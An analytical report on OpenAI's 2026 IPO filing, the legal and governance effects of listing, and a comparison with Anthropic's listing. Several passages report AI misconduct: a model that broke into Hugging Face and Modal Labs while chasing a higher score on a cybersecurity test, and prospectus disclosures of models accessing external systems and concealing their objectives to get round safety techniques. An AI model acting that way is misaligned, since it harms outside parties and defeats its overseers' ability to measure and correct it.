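A company might file early to keep open the option of listing. That reason was about as strong in January as in June, so it does not explain why OpenAI filed when it did. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI might file in late 2026, but OpenAI filed several months earlier than that.

Competition with Anthropic could explain the change. By January, OpenAI was reportedly aiming to list before Anthropic, in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*. *IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision* sets out a theory in which companies go public partly because their competitors may do so. The IPO adviser Lise Buyer told Morningstar that the first company to list can influence which companies and measures investors use for comparison, but that the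 second can learn from the first one's difficulties.

OpenAI announced its draft a week after Anthropic but may have submitted it first, so Anthropic's announcement explains the timing of OpenAI's announcement better than the timing of its filing. The end of Musk's lawsuit on 18 May fits a filing in late May just as well. By late June, OpenAI was considering a date that could put it behind Anthropic, so listing first was probably not its overriding aim. A company that wants to be able to respond to a rival also has good reason to file early and keep the option of listing, so rivalry and the value of that option are compatible explanations.

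OpenAI may have wanted to reassure its staff, many of whom are paid partly in shares they can't easily sell. Altman told them in the same message that he expected an IPO "within the next year" and that a tender offer at $687.69 a share was coming "very soon", Babu reported. The timing fits, but the tender offer made the filing less necessary as reassurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* was more sceptical of the whole message and suggested that Altman had good reason to wait because Anthropic's growth looked stronger and OpenAI was still losing money.

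Private investors needed reassurance too. In April, some had questioned OpenAI's $852 billion valuation and change of strategy, according to Financial Times reporting carried in Yahoo Finance's *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*. SoftBank had a more pressing reason to welcome a filing, because it had until March 2027 to repay a $40 billion loan taken out mostly to invest in OpenAI. If the filing was meant to help SoftBank borrow, it did not work for long, since talks on a new loan backed by SoftBank's OpenAI stake stalled within days of the announcement, according to Traders Union's *SoftBank shares fall 8% as OpenAI-backed loan talks stall*.

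There is no direct evidence that OpenAI filed to reassure anyone, and a notice warning that a listing "may be a while" would have been an odd way to do so. According to Kitson, OpenAI was seeking new private funding by November, partly to protect itself in case the listing planned for 2027 was delayed.

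## What is easier to do as a private company

OpenAI never said which of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. But the duties that US law places on listed companies indicate which decisions would become harder after a listing, and economists have measured how companies behave before and after an IPO.

OpenAI already has some of the duties of a listed company. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, also covers private share sales, and large private investors can negotiate for financial statements and forecasts that the public never sees. A listing would mostly increase the number of people who get the information and can sue over it.

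### Quarterly accounts and sudden news

A listed US company publishes audited accounts once a year, on Form 10-K, and unaudited accounts after each of the other three quarters, on Form 10-Q. Its managers must explain the results and describe any known trend that is reasonably likely to affect future results. The company must also file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, after certain events, such as the departure of a chief executive or the signing of a major contract outside its ordinary business. The SEC added serious cybersecurity incidents to these events in 2023.

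Publishing quarterly accounts makes it harder to spend on projects that won't bring in money soon. Suppose OpenAI spent $10 billion on a research project that would produce nothing to sell for 18 months. It would report the cost six times before it could report any revenue from the project. A private company would lose as much, but far fewer people would see the losses as they built up.

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. The questions were hypothetical, and the survey was not designed to compare listed companies with private ones.

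A listed OpenAI could probably pause training for a few weeks without filing anything straight away, because no item on the 8-K list covers a halt in training. If the halt would delay a product that investors were counting on, the company would probably have to mention it in the next quarterly report. OpenAI did pause training as a private company in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An AI model had broken into two other technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and Altman said the incident had forced the pause. Because OpenAI was private, he could choose when to talk about it, whereas the head of a listed company would first have had to ask lawyers whether investors needed to know.

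On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting listed companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single half-year report on a new Form 10-S (SEC, 2026). A company would choose once a year by ticking a box on its 10-K, according to Skadden's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), which calls the plan the most significant change to periodic reporting since 1970. The SEC also asked whether to limit the option to groups such as smaller companies (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*), which would exclude OpenAI.

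Many investors disliked the idea. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two other bodies had warned of wider information gaps and higher costs. *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* (Zach, 2026) reported that no federal rule proposal had ever met so much opposition. The change was still a proposal on 24 November, when *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

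Researchers disagree on how much the change would help a company with long projects. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) found that US companies cut investment when they had to report more often between 1950 and 1970. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found no material effect on investment in the United Kingdom, which introduced quarterly reporting in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. The British rule is a weak test, because companies could satisfy it with a short written statement instead of full accounts. But fewer than 10% of the British companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015, which suggests that OpenAI's investors might expect quarterly figures whatever the SEC decides.

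### Keeping research secret

Listed companies do not have to reveal everything that matters to their share price. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone is not fraud under Rule 10b-5. A company may withhold a research result unless a specific rule requires disclosure or the omission makes its other statements misleading. OpenAI could therefore list and still keep its training methods secret.

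A private OpenAI can show an unreleased model to a few large funds when it asks them for money. This would be harder if it were listed, because Regulation FD requires a listed company that intentionally gives important information to selected investors or analysts to publish it at the same time. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company has to publish it promptly, generally within 24 hours. The rule has an exception for people who agree to keep the information confidential, so a listed OpenAI could still show the model to a few funds, but they generally couldn't trade its shares until the information was public.

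Insider trading law would create a different problem for OpenAI's own staff. Employees who know something important that the public doesn't are not allowed to buy or sell the company's shares. Listed companies usually stop many employees from trading for several weeks around the end of each quarter, and can extend the ban for people who work on something sensitive. At most companies, the extended ban covers a few executives and lawyers who know about a merger, but at an AI company it might cover hundreds of researchers who know that a training run has failed or that a new model is far better than expected.

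If OpenAI, as a public company, kept a discovery secret for six months because it was dangerous, the researchers who made it might be unable to sell their shares during that time. They could avoid some of this by setting up an automatic selling plan, but only before learning the secret, and directors and senior officers then have to wait at least 90 days before the first sale. OpenAI's tender offers are simpler because the company decides when they happen and who can buy, though the fraud rules still apply.

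Some evidence suggests that secrecy matters for research. In *Entrepreneurial Exits and Innovation*, Aggarwal and Hsu (2014) found that the quality of venture-backed biotechnology companies' patents was highest while the companies were private and lowest after they listed. Companies that had been acquired fell between the two. Aggarwal and Hsu thought this was partly explained by differences in how well companies could keep information confidential. Because patents are public, the study is probably better evidence of which projects companies choose than of how well they hide the results.

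### Lawsuits and activist shareholders

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought shares in an IPO sue if the registration statement misstated or left out something important. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. If the company sold shares at $100 and they were worth $60 when the buyers sued, it could owe up to $40 a share, less any part of the fall that it could prove had another cause.

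Ambitious forecasts are legally risky in a prospectus. If OpenAI's prospectus repeated Altman and Pachocki's March 2028 forecast for automated research and the company missed the date, people who bought shares could argue that it had known of problems and left them out. Missing the date would not by itself make the company liable. A 1995 federal law protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings from many such claims, but it excludes IPOs.

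Risk warnings in a prospectus are easy to include and help the company in court. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

After the IPO, shareholders who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to show that managers knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. These cases often follow a sharp fall in the share price. If OpenAI paused a model and its shares dropped, some shareholders might claim that it had hidden the problem behind the pause. They would have to identify an earlier false statement, so OpenAI should win if it had been honest about its difficulties, but it would still have to pay lawyers and perhaps hand over internal messages. Managers who expect this may be slower to announce a pause, or more careful about what researchers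 write down.

Listing also lets anyone buy shares and campaign for a different strategy. An activist investor typically buys a few percent of a company, criticises it in public and asks other shareholders to vote for new directors. OpenAI's spending on distant goals would be an obvious target. An activist's influence would depend on who holds the votes. Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, and some might use them to ask for more caution. The SEC moved in September to scrap its rules on these proposals (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*), so this pressure could weaken before OpenAI lists.

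### How companies change after an IPO

The effect of a listing on research is hard to measure because companies choose when to list. They often list just after a success, and their next results would probably be less impressive even if they had stayed private. To get around this problem, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) takes nearly 2,000 US companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003 and compares those that completed it with those that withdrew. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq falls in the two months after they file. Such a fall should have little to do with the quality of any one company's future research, so it creates almost random differences in which companies list.

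Companies that listed produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but the patents were worse. Over the following five years, other inventors cited them about 40% less, after adjusting for the year and the type of technology. Inventors at the listed companies were also 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed did less important work. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies for their technology.

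Inventors may leave after an IPO because they can finally sell their shares, but this applies only weakly to OpenAI, whose staff can already sell some of theirs in tender offers. Patents are also a poor measure of research at an AI company that keeps its best methods secret. Bernstein's finding that the decline was smaller at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board may matter more. It suggests that managers who fear for their jobs choose safer projects. If so, a company whose managers have secure jobs would lose less by listing.

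*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested roughly twice as much each year relative to their assets, and they increased investment more when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if pressure over quarterly results were the cause.

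But the private companies in that study were mostly small businesses with a few owners, who often managed the company themselves. OpenAI, by contrast, has Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as outside investors, and they may want returns as much as stock market investors do. The study also measured investment mostly in physical assets, so it has little to do with spending on research.

*Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano, Patel and colleagues, 2021), a later study with better data, found instead that listed companies invested more than private ones, especially in research and development. It used US corporate tax returns, which cover private companies of every size, and weighted the data to make the two groups comparable. Companies also put a larger share of their investment into research after an IPO and reduced that share if they went private again.

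Access to money may explain much of the disagreement. Gilje and Taillard's *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (2016) followed 74,670 US natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less than listed ones to changes in gas prices. Gilje and Taillard attributed this to private companies' more limited access to capital. Acharya and Xu's *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017) found that listed companies had more and better patents than similar private ones in industries that rely on outside money, but no significant advantage in industries that can fund research from their own profits.

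OpenAI relies on outside money more than almost any company, which suggests that a listing could help its research. The benefit may be smaller than these studies imply, because the private companies in them had trouble raising money, while OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single private round. The evidence gives OpenAI some reason to worry about how a listing would affect its researchers and the originality of their work, but less reason to think that a listed company can't spend heavily on the future.

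### Anthropic's delay after listing

Anthropic's listing on 19 November tested part of OpenAI's claim. The company raised $81 billion, the most in any IPO so far (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

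Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January to improve its alignment work and its protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, and that its existing models remained on sale.

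Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, even though the company had said it might extend the delay. This is some evidence that investors don't punish pauses. They may have thought better security was worth a six-week delay, since a thief who copied the weights would have Anthropic's most valuable product. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have been reacting to those rather than the delay. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were exaggerated.

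The delay may not have been entirely new to investors either. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The disclosure was already in the 26 October version, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that day. It is unclear whether this was the same delay or an earlier one. If it was the same, people who bought shares in the IPO had already accepted most of it, and the 7% rise is very weak evidence of what they thought of it.

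According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures might slow the company's progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, and that its directors' wider duties as leaders of a public benefit corporation could reduce the value of the shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted in June that those duties would put off some investors. The warnings should make a pause easier to defend, because a shareholder who sued over lost revenue would have trouble claiming not to have been warned.

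Shareholders also had little power to stop the delay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share gives a company set up by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Other shareholders who dislike a pause can sell their shares, but they can't vote the managers out.

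Anthropic also had enough money to wait. It had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the whole filing (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that had to sell more shares within a few months would care much more about a fall in its share price.

Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down how much it would give up for safety. Amodei proposed that any company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Nolan reported that Anthropic itself would try only 14 days. This delay is weak evidence against Mowshowitz's first conclusion, since Anthropic wanted a law before accepting a longer one.

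So a listed AI company can pause for six weeks, at least if its founders control the votes and it has plenty of cash. A year-long pause that left it without a competitive product would be much harder. According to Estrada, Altman called September "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of safety, and he may have been thinking of something closer to the longer pause.

### What the public learns from a listing

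The same duties that make some decisions harder also let outsiders check what a company says about itself. For example, Mowshowitz cited figures reported by Bloomberg that gave Anthropic revenue of $16.8 billion and an "adjusted" operating margin of 11% for the third quarter of 2026, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, often including the shares that a company gives its staff. A few days later, Anthropic amended its filing, which showed an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion under standard accounting, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The filing also revealed $895.4 billion in commitments to pay for computing.

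OpenAI has published its monthly revenue but no comparable figures for its profits or commitments. Governments, customers who depend on its models, and companies that build data centres for it therefore can't easily judge whether it will be able to pay its bills. People bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares after reading about its loss and commitments, which also weakens the argument that only private investors will pay for long projects.

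Anthropic also had to be more open about safety. Radar Digital reported that the prospectus described incidents in which four AI models had accessed external systems during security tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found warnings that the company's models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." Anthropic had often said such things in blog posts, but in a registration statement a company is liable for leaving out important facts and can't move the unfavourable ones somewhere less prominent.

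Securities law, however, requires companies to disclose risks to investors, not risks to everybody else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about risks to the public and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Anthropic described even a catastrophe partly as a cost to the company, warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm, as Nolan reported. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic had treated the danger to humanity too briefly, in order to look like a normal company. From a listing, the public would therefore learn a lot about OpenAI's finances, but about its safety mainly where safety could affect the share price.

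Staying private would not free OpenAI from commercial pressure either. In September, before Anthropic listed, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive AI companies into a "race to the bottom". The TechTrenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* traces how Anthropic dropped a binding safety commitment while it was still private. The commitment was in place when investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and was gone by the time they valued it at $380 billion. The blogger does not claim that the higher valuation caused the change, and the dates alone can't show that it did. But they show that a private company can drop such a promise without pressure from the stock market.

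OpenAI's private investors can also press for returns. Amazon, for instance, tied most of its investment to a listing or a technological milestone. Private shareholders can't sell as easily as public ones, so OpenAI doesn't face a falling share price every time it disappoints them. But it has to go back to investors whenever it needs more money, and it lowered its target valuation between September and December.

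## Who would control OpenAI after a listing

At most listed companies, shareholders elect the directors, who work for the shareholders' benefit. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, investors and staff own most of the shares, but the OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors, and in some decisions the directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests. Someone who bought shares in an OpenAI IPO would get a claim on its profits but very little say in its decisions.

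### Who owns the shares

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group PBC and Microsoft about 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI then sold about a seventh of the company in its $122 billion funding round, so each earlier holder's percentage should have fallen by about a seventh.

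| Holder | October 2025 | After the 2026 round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% |
| Employees and other earlier investors | 47% | 40% |
| Buyers in the 2026 round | none | 14% |

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, also estimated the Foundation's stake at 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. It assumed that all $122 billion bought new shares. This may slightly overstate the dilution, because $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on a listing or a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the Foundation would hold about 23%. A listing would meet Amazon's condition and bring in public shareholders. If OpenAI sold 4% of itself, as SpaceX did, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3% to 21.4%.

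The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would receive.

### Who chooses the directors

The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of share, Class N, that only the Foundation holds, and does not depend on these percentages. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a study by two Harvard legal scholars, cites OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. Under it, a single Class N share gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections. The Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the whole board.

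The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and nobody outside the Foundation elects them. In September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, including Altman and Taylor. Nine also sat on the company's board, and the tenth, Zico Kolter, attends its meetings without a vote.

Other shareholders have one power over the company's board, which is to remove directors. This takes two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation's stake, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, or three directors on a board of nine. Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite", because two-thirds is hard to reach and the Foundation picks the replacements.

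Microsoft has probably lost the ability to block a director's removal by itself. If every share carries one vote, it had about 36% of the votes outside the Foundation in October 2025, which was enough, but only about 30% after the 2026 round, which is slightly too few. An IPO would reduce its share a little further. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) suggested that the Foundation's own shares would help it defend a director and that dilution could weaken this defence. But if Fried and Reiter have read the certificate correctly, the Foundation's shares don't count in this vote, so diluting them makes no difference.

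### What the directors may consider

OpenAI Group is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's stated benefit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which the company and the Foundation both call their mission.

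The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Suppose one version of a product would earn OpenAI $2 billion, while a cheaper version would earn $500 million but benefit the public more. The directors could probably defend either choice in court. Fried and Reiter note that directors could give profit a weight of a third, or less, without breaking the law.

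The rule is stricter for safety and security issues, where OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, insisted on this before letting the restructuring proceed.

A director could still count the $5 billion indirectly, by arguing that OpenAI needs it to stay ahead of less careful companies and that staying ahead serves the mission. The rule excludes shareholders' interests, but it can't easily exclude an argument that money is a means to the mission. The rule's effect also depends heavily on which decisions count as safety decisions, and in September Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the term. The group had earlier regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other conflicts between mission and profit,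 such as lobbying.

Delaware law requires the directors to balance three interests, but OpenAI's certificate requires them to ignore two of those interests in safety decisions. The certificate presents this rule as the result of having already balanced the three, and OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) cites a section of Delaware law that lets a certificate change how a board manages its company. That is probably enough to make the rule valid, but Fried and Reiter found no Delaware cases that explain how the balancing duty works, so a court would have little precedent to rely on.

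### The Safety and Security Committee

Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can order safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The attorneys general required the committee to stay within the Foundation and its chair to stay off the company's board. Kolter receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about safety.

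The committee also has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. This right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company, and a board resolution of September 2024 defines the committee's authority. Neither document is public. A listing might show the public what the committee can veto, because US rules generally require a company to file important contracts outside its ordinary business with its S-1.

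### Who could sue

Only shareholders can sue directors over the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold a minimum stake. Section 365 gives no such right to people who benefit from the mission or whom the company harms.

In an unlisted public benefit corporation, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they must own 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a listing would therefore lower the minimum holding from $20 billion to $2 million.

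Few of OpenAI's private investors could meet the 2% test alone. At the March valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia hold that much, but Amazon committed only $15 billion without conditions. After a listing, an employee with about 2,900 shares could sue, since those shares would be worth about $2 million at the $687.69 price in the tender offer Altman described in June. So could 2,000 people together with $1,000 of shares each. Shareholders of ordinary Delaware companies need no minimum holding to sue on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook, a free collection of legal teaching texts. A listing would therefore bring OpenAI close to the normal position.

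An investor might bring such a suit claiming that the directors had given up too much profit, or a safety campaigner who owned enough shares might claim that they had neglected the mission. Shareholders suing on a company's behalf generally must have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so a campaigner would need to buy them beforehand.

More people could sue, but winning would still be hard. The directors need only show that they were informed and disinterested, and that some sensible person would approve their decision. Fried and Reiter add that OpenAI's certificate shields directors from damages over how they strike the balance unless they had a personal conflict of interest, so there is little money to win. An investor who lost money because OpenAI halted a model on safety grounds would have an even weaker case, since the certificate also rules out liability for following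 the mission-only rule.

All this concerns only the balancing duty. Shareholders could still sue over false statements in the prospectus without meeting the minimum holding requirement.

### Which terms would bind a listed company

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, secured 20 commitments from OpenAI between them. A listing would not by itself cancel any of these, because OpenAI Group PBC would be the same legal company the day after its IPO, with the same certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI and California would both have to consent in writing to end their agreement.

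Some of OpenAI's commitments would matter more after a listing. Stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one shareholder holds more than half the votes for the board. OpenAI could probably claim this exemption, but its agreement with California would still require an independent majority. That requirement is weakened because OpenAI's own board decides who counts as independent. The company must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year, while Delaware law requires only a statement to shareholders every two years.

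The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the attorneys general required the company to adopt, may surprise investors. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. Not For Private Gain wrote that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the certificate.

The Foundation keeps control only while it holds Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. It would have to tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in the rights of Class N. The agreement gives the attorney general time to object and hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but no veto. To block a change, Bonta would have to go to court and argue that the directors had breached their duty to the charity.

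A normal IPO would probably not need the 21 days' notice, because selling shares to the public does not change Class N. But the company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue most new shares that carry a vote in director elections. If the shares sold in the IPO carry that vote, the Foundation will have to agree first. Not For Private Gain wants the Foundation to publish any such approval. The group also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive an IPO.

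### Would a listing weaken the nonprofit's control?

OpenAI has answered doubts about the nonprofit's role in much the same way since 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general that May, OpenAI (2025) accused critics of "serious misconceptions" and wrote that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. The nonprofit formally has that control, but critics mostly question whether the people who hold these powers will use them.

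The same nine people sit on both boards. They must serve only the mission when they act for the Foundation, but on most matters must balance it against profit when they act for the company. Not For Private Gain argued that if their main loyalty is to the company, the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is meaningless, because they would be dismissing themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The attorneys general required annual training on the directors' duties and the appointment, by late October 2026, of a second director who serves only the Foundation. As of early September, OpenAI had not named one, and the two directors it added in July had joined both boards.

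People disagree more about whether the nonprofit ever acts against the company's wishes. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong even then, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023. It apparently did so in part over safety, although Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have had other reasons. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and two days later the board agreed to take Altman back. All but one of the remaining directors left. The episode supports a different criticism, that the nonprofit can have full legal control and still have to give in to employees and investors.

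More recent evidence is mixed. Kolter testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. But Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any staff of its own. OpenAI's security team linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation into the attack.

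The critics also need to show that a listing would make the directors less willing to use their powers. Several pressures could have that effect. Employees' shares would lose value on the day the committee halted a model, and employees defeated the board in 2023. The Foundation's wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares, and its warrant rewards very fast growth, which Not For Private Gain feared could bias decisions about releasing models. The group counted six of the ten Foundation directors as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, David Vélez and Robin Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers.

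Most of these pressures already exist, however. OpenAI's staff can sell shares in tender offers, the Foundation has had its stake since 2025, and a director's customer relationship does not depend on a listing. A listing would add a daily share price and many more shareholders, but those shareholders could not elect the directors or take over the company without the Foundation's consent. This protection could help directors who wanted to pause a model, but it would apply equally to directors who did not. Not For Private Gain argued more generally that if people loyal to the company held the Foundation's powers, those powers would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

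The Foundation might also agree to give up some of its powers to please investors. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit as a shareholder without control. The company dropped the plan only after talks with the attorneys general of two states, which showed they were willing to stop such a change. There is stronger evidence that the nonprofit's oversight is weak today than that a listing would weaken it much further.

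### The risk that the nonprofit does too much

Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite problem, that people who answer to nobody may hurt both investors and their own cause. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced an end to sales by its Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, because Altman stayed and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left.

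Two cases are a small sample, and both involve unusual fights. But Fried and Reiter also show why more familiar examples should do little to reassure OpenAI's investors. For example, a charitable trust controls about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, which has been listed for decades. The trust exists to raise money for a school, so it benefits from Hershey's profits, whereas OpenAI's Foundation may have to stop OpenAI from making profits.

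### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, listed with control split between its founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Trust generally elects most of the board. OpenAI's Foundation chooses all of OpenAI's directors, but it also has a very large financial stake in the company, and Altman sits on the Foundation's board. Anthropic's trustees are not supposed to have such a stake in Anthropic.

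Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders dismiss the trustees, a power OpenAI's shareholders lack. They wrote in May, before Anthropic published its prospectus, and noted that the full terms were not public. If the founders' 50.1% counts in that vote, other shareholders would need the founders' support to use the switch. The founders would also need support from other shareholders, as long as the switch requires more than a bare majority.

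No attorney general oversees Anthropic's trust in the way they oversee the OpenAI Foundation, because Anthropic chose its arrangement freely and did not begin as a charity. Jennings or Bonta could take the Foundation's directors to court if they let OpenAI neglect safety for money. Fried and Reiter think the kill switch makes Anthropic safer for investors than OpenAI, but also makes Anthropic's trustees more likely to do too little.

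## Self-improving AI as a reason to delay the listing

OpenAI's structure would protect its directors from most shareholder pressure after a listing, but Altman still told his staff there might be good reasons to stay private. His stated reason was that AI might soon start to improve itself.

### The Slack message

Altman posted his message on Slack, a workplace chat service, on Monday 8 June, at about the time OpenAI published its notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026). The technology news site The Information reported the message two days later. OpenAI did not dispute the report and told Reuters it had nothing to add to Monday's statement. The other news stories about the message all rely on The Information, so they don't confirm it independently.

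They also mix Altman's own words with reporters' summaries. The table separates the two, using Babu's account and PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*.

| Subject | Altman's words | Reporters' paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "within the next year" | He expects OpenAI to list in that time |
| Reason for filing | "filing now gives us optionality if we want to go sooner" | None |
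| RSI | "the more it could be advantageous to delay an IPO" | A quick listing becomes less likely if AI can create new AI |
| Why stay private | "technology and the world may change in surprising ways" | None |
| Money for computing | None | This need could bring the listing forward |
| Tender offer | "very soon" | The price is $687.69 a share |

Altman's wording is more cautious than some paraphrases of it. He wrote that a fast takeoff "could" make a delay advantageous, while PYMNTS wrote that a quicker listing "would become less likely". The Decoder said in its headline that the IPO "slips", although OpenAI had never announced a date.

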